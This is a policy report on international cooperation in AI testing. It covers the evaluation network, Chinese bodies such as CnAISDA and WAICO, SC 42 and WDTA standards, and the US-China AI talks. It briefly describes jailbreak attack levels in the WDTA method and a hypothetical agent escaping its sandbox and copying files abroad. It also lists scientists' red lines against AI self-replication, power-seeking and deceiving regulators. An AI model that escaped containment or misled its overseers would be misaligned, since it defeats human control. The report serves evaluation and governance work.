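In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

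Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and record and debug a run. It also covers *capability elicitation*, adjusting the prompts, tools and other settings until the model performs as well as it can. A tester who skips this step may report that a model can't do something it could do with a better setup.

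Suppose institutes in Canada and Singapore give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 20 in Canada, where testers stop each run after 50 steps, and 35 in Singapore, where they allow 200. If 15 of the successes in Singapore came after step 50, the step limit could explain the whole difference, but a minister who saw only the totals might conclude that Singapore had tested a more dangerous model. To check, the institutes need to keep detailed logs and be willing to exchange them.

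Individual members have also published advice on problems that the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test should inform, and to run a quick version before a thorough one.

The institutes have also held joint testing exercises. In early 2025, DigiChina described China's involvement in them as uncertain. It is still unclear from the official accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings, which mention neither a Chinese participant nor an invitation to CnAISDA. The clearest evidence of Chinese participation in the network is still that a handful of Chinese experts joined sessions in San Francisco, before CnAISDA existed.

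Chinese evaluators don't need a seat to use the network's guidance, since it is public, but without one they can't help write it.

### Whether the network should admit CnAISDA

The most practical reason to admit China to the network is probably that it would make test results easier to compare. Chinese and Western testers now choose their test settings separately. If they ran a few identical tests on the same open model, they could find out how much of the disagreement between their results comes from the model and how much from the testers.

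Membership might also give earlier warning of danger. Singer and colleagues point out that a harmful capability could appear first in a Chinese laboratory, and foreign institutes would want to know before the model was released. But for now, CnAISDA itself may not find out before release. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The CAC, which can test chatbots before their launch, isn't a member of CnAISDA.

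CnAISDA's lack of its own testing power seems a poor reason to exclude it from a network that invited two countries without institutes. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and UK AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model. CnAISDA's lack of staff is a more practical problem. If the network asked it to run 500 test questions by the end of the month, one of its member institutions would have to volunteer people and computers.

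CnAISDA's ties to the Chinese state are a more serious obstacle. Every member of the network has government backing, but Western governments would worry that test methods might reach the Chinese military, and CCID's work for the military industry gives them a reason to. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers predicted that it would discourage exchanges on technical subjects, where the limits are unclear.

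It is also unclear how far CnAISDA represents the officials who regulate AI in China. Its founding document refers to existential risks, but after visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that regulators were still mainly concerned with controlling information. The group thought Beijing was more likely to accept proposals about criminals using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than proposals about loss of control.

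The existing members might also become less candid with one another. In its contribution to the network's discussions, Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold chemical, biological and cyber test sets and the details of jailbreaks. Allies can discuss some of the withheld material privately. If CAICT's staff took part, an American tester would be less likely to explain which prompt got a model to describe a nerve agent, and the other members would not learn it either.

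These objections are much stronger against full membership than against a limited joint test. The network could invite CnAISDA's members to a joint exercise on a topic such as refusals in different languages, using a model that anyone can download and questions that would not help an attacker. Singapore's work with BAAI on red teaming is a smaller-scale precedent. The exercise would also show whether CnAISDA can get its members to do the work and share their logs.

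### Whether the World AI Cooperation Organization will replace it

*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a September 2025 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that CnAISDA would soon lose its role. The article argued that a new world AI organisation, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed that July, would become China's main vehicle for AI safety governance and its counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI.

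The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) now exists, at least formally. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Another eight joined soon afterwards. China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, according to a November report on a foreign ministry briefing (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, 2026).

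| | CnAISDA | International network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2025 | November 2024 | Agreement signed July 2026 |
| Members | Eight Chinese institutions | Nine countries and the EU | 37 countries by August 2026 |
| Main work | Representing China in talks on AI safety | Comparing and improving evaluation methods | Spreading AI skills and technology, especially to developing countries |

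Only Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO. It could pass test methods from one to the other, though there is no sign yet that it plans to.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. These don't look like the priorities of a safety institute. Veronika Blablová, an expert in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), saw WAICO mostly as a container for projects China was already running with individual countries. An organisation with dozens of member states would also be an awkward substitute for a national institute, because Chinese experts who spoke for it would have to speak for Brazil and Indonesia too.

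CnAISDA has remained active. It held its closed-door dialogue in Shanghai two days after the WAICO ceremony, and Tsinghua University wrote afterwards that the association would continue to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. Graylin and colleagues also still counted it among China's growing group of safety bodies. Geopolitechs' prediction had not come true by late 2026, although WAICO was still too new to have taken over anything.

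WAICO could most plausibly intrude on standards work. The RCC, a communications organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among its functions, and WAICO's council can set up working groups. If one of these groups wrote a common safety test for WAICO's members, Chinese evaluators might put more effort into that than into talks with a network that hasn't admitted them. Institutes in countries that haven't joined WAICO might still be able to follow the work, because the council can grant those countries observer status. Graylin and colleagues recommend that Western governments consider observer status and take part in any technical work on evaluation standards.

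## Joint work in international and European standards bodies

China has a seat on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, though not in the network of safety institutes. A Chinese and an American expert are jointly editing one of the committee's standards on measuring AI performance. Elsewhere, work called "joint" can be as limited as a European giving a speech in Shanghai, or some Americans reviewing a document that a Chinese company wrote. No Western testing institute is known to accept Chinese test results for AI models in place of its own.

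### How SC 42 works

SC 42 is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which both publish voluntary international standards. It first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI, the American standards institute, runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, is the chair until the end of 2027.

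The members are countries, each represented by its national standards body: ANSI for the United States, the British Standards Institution (BSI) for Britain and the Standardization Administration of China for China. Each country has one vote. The national bodies also nominate experts to the working groups, which write the drafts. An evaluation researcher in London would therefore normally join through BSI. Some organisations instead take part as liaisons, which can contribute but not vote. One is MLCommons, an engineering consortium that makes AI benchmarks.

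A project begins with a proposal, which the national bodies have eight or twelve weeks to vote on. If it passes, a working group writes a draft. The national bodies comment on the draft and later vote on a near-final version. SC 42 usually allows two or three years for the whole process. In that time a developer may release several generations of models, so the committee is better suited to standardizing general methods than particular test questions.

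Most decisions at plenary meetings of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 are unanimous, but its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record a disagreement over a Chinese-edited proposal for describing machine learning models. Britain and the United States objected to putting it to a ballot, and seven countries abstained. The ballot went ahead, and the project is now in development under Chinese leadership. Britain and the United States also objected to two Indian-edited proposals at the same meeting, so their objection was not necessarily an attempt to block China. The resolutions give no reasons for any of the objections.

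China prepares its positions in a national "mirror" committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, the general AI subcommittee whose secretariat is at CESI. Its name is easily confused with that of the international SC 42. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 27 working groups, 602 member companies and 106 experts registered with the international SC 42. Those experts share one national vote, but they have more influence in the working groups, where participants settle the wording by discussion and a country that sends nobody has little say. By December 2025, Chinese experts led two of the international committee's five main working groups, on data and on computational methods.

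TC260, which wrote China's test for chatbots, mirrors SC 27, the international committee on information security, rather than SC 42. CESI hosts the secretariats of the Chinese mirror committees for both, so the two can coordinate, but a foreigner who meets the Chinese delegation at SC 42 may not meet anyone who worked on the chatbot test.

The mirror committee has let at least one foreign company help draft tests for large models. In December 2025 China published GB/T 45288, a three-part standard that CESI calls the country's first national evaluation framework for such models. Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts, one of which covers test metrics and methods, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Siemens's role is stronger evidence of foreign participation than anything in TC260's public record on AI.

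### A shared standard for measuring performance

The clearest case of shared drafting is ISO/IEC 4213. The first version, a technical specification from 2022, explains how to measure the performance of a classifier, such as a spam filter. SESEC lists it among six published international standards that Chinese experts led.

In April 2024, SC 42 agreed unanimously to hold a ballot on a broader successor, which also covers models that predict numbers, group similar items or make recommendations. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) name Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as the project's proposed co-editors. The project went to the computational methods group, which a Chinese expert leads. It became a draft international standard on 29 May 2026 and will replace the 2022 version, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS)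 page *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026).

India has adopted the 2022 text without changes, and its edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), sets out what a tester has to do:

- use the same test data for every model in a comparison
- keep test items out of the training data
- use no information from the test data to adjust a model's settings
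- leave the hardware and system software unchanged during the test
- report any use of accelerators, such as graphics chips

The specification also warns testers not to compare models by accuracy unless the categories are of similar size. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 chatbot replies, 40 of which are harmful, and labels every reply harmless. It is right 960 times, so its accuracy is 96 percent, but its *recall*, the share of harmful replies it catches, is zero. The specification defines recall and several other measures that would expose the problem.

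None of this covers how to judge an open-ended answer or test an agent. But Chinese and Western testers use classifiers to score large numbers of replies, and they could use ISO/IEC 4213 to check those classifiers. The rule on separating training and test data, in a specification that Chinese experts led, would also fill a gap in TC260's GB/T 45654.

A newer SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, deals directly with chatbots. Singapore proposed the standard, which covers benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Experts from the United States, Britain and China were due to attend the April 2026 plenary that discussed it. MLCommons is also contributing. A working group has drafted the standard, but it is still at an early stage.

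BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* justifies the project on the grounds that testers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The standard will explain what a good assessment has to cover and how to interpret and document the results. But it won't set figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could ask 200 questions and another 2,000, and both might comply. TC260's standard, by contrast, gives exact sample sizes.

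The proposal cites the safety institutes' joint tests and UK AISI's Inspect software as examples of current practice. Methods from a network that excludes China could therefore end up in a standard that Chinese experts can amend and vote on. This is probably a better route than TC260 for a Western evaluator who wants Chinese testers to adopt a method, because most foreigners see a TC260 draft only when it is nearly finished.

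### Europeans at the Shanghai forum

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. It cooperates with SC 42 under the Vienna Agreement, which allows European and international bodies to develop a standard together. Chinese experts could therefore affect a European standard through SC 42 without sitting on JTC 21.

On 17 July 2026, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the International Forum on AI Standardization, part of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Hallensleben argued that European standards work should move beyond supporting regulation and help buyers compare products, and proposed an AI Solution Quality Index that would rate a system for a particular use on about 20 indicators instead of passing or failing it.

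CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that the visit included discussions with CESI and the Chinese mirror committee about possible cooperation in governance, testing and standardisation methods. It doesn't mention a joint project or draft, though the discussions may lead to one.

The organisers also released or launched several documents and programmes. SESEC names the bodies behind them, though some of its lists end with "others":

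| Document or programme | Main Chinese bodies named | Foreign bodies or companies named |
|---|---|---|
| QiuSuo AI Benchmark Suite 2.0 | CESI, National Health Commission, Huawei, Baidu and three state-owned companies | None |
| Guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) | CESI, Shanghai AI Research Institute | BSI, Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Agent connection standards and a model of business AI maturity | CESI, Peking University, National Health Commission | None |
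| Reports on agents in online commerce and on agent ethics | CESI, Peking University, Alibaba | None |
| Partnership programme for trustworthy AI | CESI, Shanghai AI Research Institute | A UN industrial development alliance, TÜV SÜD, Microsoft China |

BSI's name on the robotics guidelines is the strongest sign of European drafting here, but SESEC says only that BSI helped launch them, and it describes their contents in the future tense. BSI may have written whole chapters or only agreed to take part. QiuSuo, the only benchmark in the table, covers language models and agents. Its named publishers include no foreign organisation, although version 2.0 is called the "international version".

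A 2025 report on AI standards by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-organised body, lists people from BSI, the SESEC project and the Cloud Security Alliance alongside dozens from Chinese companies and institutes. The report, which SESEC hosts on its website, names the writing team separately, and all of that team's members come from CAICT or the conference itself. The foreigners may have given useful advice, but the list doesn't show what they contributed, so it can mislead readers about their role.

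### The World Digital Technology Academy's test standards

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) presents itself as a bridge between Chinese and American companies. It is a nongovernmental organisation, founded in 2023 and registered in Geneva, and its standards are voluntary. In April 2024 it released two documents on generative AI at a side event of a United Nations conference. TechNode's *Ant, Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024) reported that the United Nations had published them, but the WDTA did. (The confusion is understandable, since the chair of the UN commission on science and technology for development was also the WDTA's honorary chairman.)

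Researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other companies wrote the document on testing generative AI applications, and reviewers came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent, according to Feng's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. The other document, WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), has 17 lead authors, all from Ant Group. The working group's three co-chairs came from OpenAI, Anthropic (misspelled in the document) and the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch. The 13 reviewers included people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Georgetown University and Carnegie Mellon University. These affiliations don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed or uses the method.

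The method measures how well a language model resists attacks. It has four levels, depending on what the attacker knows:

- **L1:** ordinary questions, varied automatically
- **L2:** known tricks, such as asking the model to play a character without rules
- **L3:** attacks developed on other models, or refined using the target's replies
- **L4:** attacks calculated from the model's own weights

For each level, the tester divides the number of risky replies by the total number of replies to get an attack success rate. The tester then weights each level's rate, adds up the results and subtracts the total from 100. A score of 90 or more is "outstanding", 80 to 90 is "good", 60 to 80 is "qualified" and anything lower gets the worst grade, "normal".

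The choice of weights can change the grade. Suppose a model with downloadable weights gives risky replies to 2 percent of L1 attacks, 8 percent of L2, 20 percent of L3 and 70 percent of L4. The standard suggests weights of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent for an open model. The calculation is

100 − (0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 70) = 87,

so the model is "good". Another laboratory might test it through an online service and use the suggested weights for a closed model, which are 40, 40, 20 and 0:

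100 − (0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 20) = 92.

The same model is now rated "outstanding" because the second laboratory couldn't try the most effective attacks. The weights are only suggestions, so a third laboratory could reach yet another score.

The standard is more careful about sampling than TC260's, since it tells testers how the number of questions affects the error, but its figures look too small. For an attack success rate of 10 percent and a margin of 2 points either way, it asks for 643 samples at 95 percent confidence. The usual formula gives

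1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 864.

The standard's figure corresponds to a confidence level of about 91 percent. This wouldn't matter much for a model far from a grade boundary, but a trial by several laboratories should catch this sort of error.

Evidence of adoption comes mostly from Ant and related companies. In March 2025, Ant International announced that AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service, was among the first companies to obtain a certificate under the standard. The certificate shows that someone has used the method, but AlipayHK has close ties to the company whose staff wrote the standard. A certificate for a model from OpenAI or Google would be much better evidence of international acceptance.

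The WDTA followed with a standard on the supply chain for large models in September 2024 and another on testing single AI agents in 2025. TechIntelPro's *WDTA unveils AI STR series for secure single AI agent testing* (2025) reports that experts from Microsoft, Google and Ant Group worked on the agent standard and that pilot certifications had begun in finance and healthcare. Ant's own account, AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard*, is similar. The pilots are promising, but the method will probably remain marginal unless regulators or large customers ask for the certificates.

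### What mutual recognition would require

Under mutual recognition, a developer could have a model tested in China and use the result in Europe, or the reverse. This would save the cost of a second test and, if the results were published, give evaluators on each side more evidence about the other's models. Countries recognize each other's tests for many ordinary products, but doing so for AI models is harder because their replies vary and people disagree about which ones are harmful.

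To accept each other's test scores, both sides would have to use the same test method, including the questions, settings and scoring rules. Each would also need confidence that the other's laboratories were competent and independent of the developer. To check, the laboratories would run the same test on the same model and compare their results. The two sides would have to agree on a pass mark only if they also wanted to accept each other's verdicts; otherwise, each country could keep its own.

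In a comparison run, laboratories in Beijing and London might download the same model and ask it the same 1,000 questions with the same settings. If the Beijing laboratory rejects 120 replies and the London laboratory rejects 80, the model scores 88 percent in Beijing and 92 percent in London. With a pass mark of 90 percent, it would pass only in London.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these scores, since the 95 percent margin of error for the difference would be only about 2.6 points even if the laboratories had drawn separate samples of questions. So they exchange their logs and find that both rejected the same 70 replies. The Beijing laboratory rejected another 50, mostly for criticising the government, and the London laboratory rejected another 10 for bad medical advice that the Beijing laboratory had missed. Better training could fix the assessors' medical errors,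 but the political disagreement comes from the two countries' rules.

The WDTA standard would not settle this dispute, because by design it leaves the definition of risk to local law and culture. A more realistic arrangement would cover only subjects the laboratories can agree on, such as malware or chemical weapons, with political content reported separately. TC260's test could fit this arrangement if testers reported a score for each type of risk.

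In October 2024, SC 42 approved a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to write guidance for designing AI certification schemes. The project, ISO/IEC 42007, could help two countries set up compatible schemes, but it can't require either one to trust the other's laboratories.

### Chinese proposals and the Western answer

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, called for dialogue among national standards bodies and faster work on technical standards for security, industry and ethics through ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. These three bodies would be natural places to agree on a test method. But ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), which summarises the parts on standards, mentions no plan for accepting foreign test results.

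Chinese standards bodies have been more specific. In the same month, the mirror committee said it would push for other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including its tests for general intelligence. A year later, CESI and its partners presented QiuSuo 2.0 as a way to promote international mutual recognition of evaluation results. TC260's WG9 is also interested in mutual recognition. At a roundtable at the Shanghai forum, participants including a BSI director and a CESI official agreed to explore ways to recognise each other's testing.

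Western bodies have so far responded with polite interest. CEN-CENELEC is willing to discuss testing but has announced no comparison run, and a BSI director's agreement at a roundtable doesn't bind the British government. SESEC doesn't name CAISI or UK AISI, whose results matter most for frontier risks, among the participants.

China's offer of QiuSuo may be part of the difficulty. Foreign laboratories that adopted it as it stands would be accepting questions and scoring rules that Chinese institutions had chosen, much as Chinese laboratories accept American choices when they use American benchmarks. But a recognition agreement would commit a laboratory to accepting the results, whereas it can stop using a borrowed benchmark at any time. ISO/IEC 42119-8 seems a better starting point because both sides can change the text, though they would still have to add the sample sizes and scoring rules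 that it leaves out.

### Technical contributor or promoter of national interests

SC 42's record gives some support to the view that China is simply a useful technical contributor. The rules in the 2022 version of ISO/IEC 4213 would be sensible in any country and do not favour Chinese products. The United States agreed to share the editing of the standard's successor. SC 42 has also influenced China, which has adopted its standards on AI terminology and management systems.

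Much evidence also points to national ambition. Zhu cites a 2018 white paper in which CESI described early AI standards work as a chance for China to take the lead. National guidelines from 2024 set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026. The mirror committee wants to turn Chinese standards into international ones and create opportunities abroad for Chinese products. At its December 2025 meeting, CESI's Yang Lei described a shift from dependence on foreign technology and test methods to a "closed loop" in which China supplies everything itself, including testing and evaluation.

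The meeting also discussed guidance on the risks of generative AI. China leads the international project, ISO/IEC 25568. Some of the project's contributors, from Alibaba Cloud, were also drafting a Chinese national standard. They planned to borrow the international framework but change the technical details so much that the result wouldn't count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version before the international one was finished. It's reasonable for a country to adapt a standard to its own laws, but companies hoping to follow one set of rules in both China and Europe would gain less from the international text.

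Like China, the United States has national ambitions in standards work. It holds SC 42's chair and secretariat and has told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Zhu advises Europeans to study American standards work as closely as Chinese work because American interests don't always match Europe's either. The two readings of China's role are compatible, since a country that wants influence in a technical committee has good reason to send competent people and write drafts that others will accept. Foreign experts can judge a Chinese proposal by its provisions, for instance by checking whether a test could be run on any developer's model and whether a foreign laboratory could repeat it.

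## Government talks and expert dialogues on AI testing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in more than two years. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to later discuss how to test advanced models before release. Neither government has since announced an exchange of test methods. Groups of Chinese and Western scientists have been much more specific about what developers should test for, but they have no authority to require the tests.

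### Geneva, May 2024

The earlier talks consisted of one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In public, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), the meeting led to an agreement later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. There was no second round, and the first is not known to have led to any joint work on testing.

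Sheehan's lists of the two delegations only partly support a common explanation, that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, but the delegation also included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the CAC, which tests chatbots before their launch. For the American side, Sheehan lists only the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. By these lists, China brought more bodies that work on AI than the United States did. But the lists don't show which officials attended, and the CAC may have sent someone who had never tested a model.

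The choice of leader may have mattered more. A department that manages relations with Washington has to deal with American sanctions and chip controls, so it had good reason to raise them. Sheehan thinks the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, would be a better choice.

### Which Chinese body suits which topic

Sheehan drew up a guide to possible Chinese counterparts after the May 2026 summit. It recommends a different body for each subject:

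| Topic | Chinese body | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and the organisations under it | Writes and enforces the binding rules |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across the ministries |
| Where the science is heading, and its long-term effects | Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the top leadership |
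| Uses in industry and related standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Has institutes, such as CAICT, that test and certify |
| International rules | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads China's AI diplomacy |

The CAC is the obvious partner for talks about testing, but it also illustrates the mismatch Sheehan sees between power and openness to foreigners. It dealt often with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market. As far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Sheehan would therefore have the CAC lead a working group on testing and another body, probably the NDRC, lead the delegation as a whole.

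CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, meets foreign experts regularly but has no clear power of its own. Sheehan was told, however, that it comes under the NDRC.

The choice of partner is awkward in another way when the subject is cyber attacks. Sheehan notes that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, is involved in testing related to software vulnerabilities. Cyber misuse is among the threats both countries most clearly share, but the Chinese officials who know most about it may include people whose job is to break into American networks.

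### From the Beijing summit to an incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent described the aim as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported in *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Chip export controls were not up for negotiation this time. Stanciuc (2026) added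 in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He led the dialogue, according to the state broadcaster, CCTV News (2026). Sheehan had identified He as the most logical counterpart for Bessent, partly because the two already dealt with each other on trade. Neither report lists the other officials present, so it's unclear whether anyone from the CAC took part.

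The leaders' summit in Washington followed within days. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, the two governments announced a modest agreement to continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in new working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

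Attaching the AI talks to the trade talks gives them a Chinese lead with real authority, but also exposes them to tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and a disagreement over extending it could easily push test methods off the agenda.

The incident channel will need some of the same definitions as AI testing. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is evaluating an agent, and the agent escapes its isolated environment and copies some files to a rented server abroad, but nobody loses money. If the channel covers only incidents that affect national security, the laboratory may have nothing to report. An engineer following version 3.0 of TC260's risk framework might still consider the escape serious, because the framework gives escapes from test environments as an example of dangerous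 behaviour. To settle such cases, the two sides would have to agree how far an agent must get, and with how little human help, before the event counts as an incident. Evaluators have to answer much the same question when they set a threshold for a dangerous capability.

### What happened in November

American and Chinese accounts of what the November round should cover differed slightly. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed three practical directions after speaking to people involved on the Chinese side. The two countries could work out a common way to classify and grade AI risks. They could agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. They could also bring AI into wider exchanges in which more countries have a say.

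Testing isn't named on that list, but it would be hard to avoid. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, and developers can do little with an answer unless they can test models for that behaviour.

On 10 November, a week before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Asked about AI guardrails the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each side had heard the other's perspective in technical-level conversations, but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

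Nothing about testing emerged from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November either. The Chinese account has one general sentence on the subject, in which Xi calls for more communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers who gives the order and doesn't require either country to test a model.

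Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round. In a 24 November opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. Rubio's remarks show that some technical discussion took place, so officials may have compared test practice in private. The next obvious opportunity for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

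Abiri argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. The logic is sound, but developers' duties are much harder to discuss than testing methods. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The CAC and CAISI could still benefit from exchanging methods, because the CAC has long experience of testing models before release and CAISI has better tests for hacking ability. American officials would probably find it easier to adopt a technique from such a meeting than a legal duty.

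### What Chinese experts want from an exchange

Several Chinese scholars proposed cooperation on evaluation around the time of the May summit. They don't speak for the government, but AI Safety in China considers their views part of the debate that shapes policy.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and suggests narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks about terminology, and scenario exercises that the two countries run together or in parallel. Parallel exercises would let the two governments work through the same emergency with their own staff and models, then compare conclusions without giving each other access to their systems.

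Talks about terminology are more necessary than they may seem. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reported. Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence in its reports on that summit and on the Shenzhen meeting, where only Trump used the American term.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on model evaluation methods and red teaming, but only on equal terms. China, Cai writes, would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. An invitation to adopt CAISI's benchmarks as a common measure would therefore probably fail. A proposal for each side to contribute one test and run the other's would have a better chance.

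Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Here the Chinese and American aims conflict, because Bessent's stated purpose in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone. If a joint test showed that a Chinese open model helps a beginner attack a company network, the two sides could agree on the result and still disagree about whether the developer should have released the model.

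Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, proposes building on the existing agreement about nuclear weapons. Sun wants more detailed risk assessments and mutually acceptable red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, and joint assessments of risks such as AI agents that escape control. Outsiders could hardly check a test of a nuclear command system, so agents seem a more promising subject for evaluation researchers.

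Chinese officials also want any rules to apply beyond China and the United States. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier the ministry had welcomed further talks with Washington while insisting on the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A test method agreed by the two governments might therefore also have to go through an international body, such as the committee SC 42, before China treated it as a standard.

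### What the scientists have agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West, among them Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group first met in England in October 2023. Its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the statement that matters most for testing. The signatories proposed five red lines for AI systems:

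- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
- substantially helping someone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyber attacks on their own
- misleading their designers or regulators about any of the above

They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a system won't cross these lines. They could do this through rigorous testing, a quantitative guarantee or a mathematical proof. At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed that once a model passes certain capability thresholds, developers make a case for its safety before deployment, with independent audits. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again called for outside evaluation before deployment.

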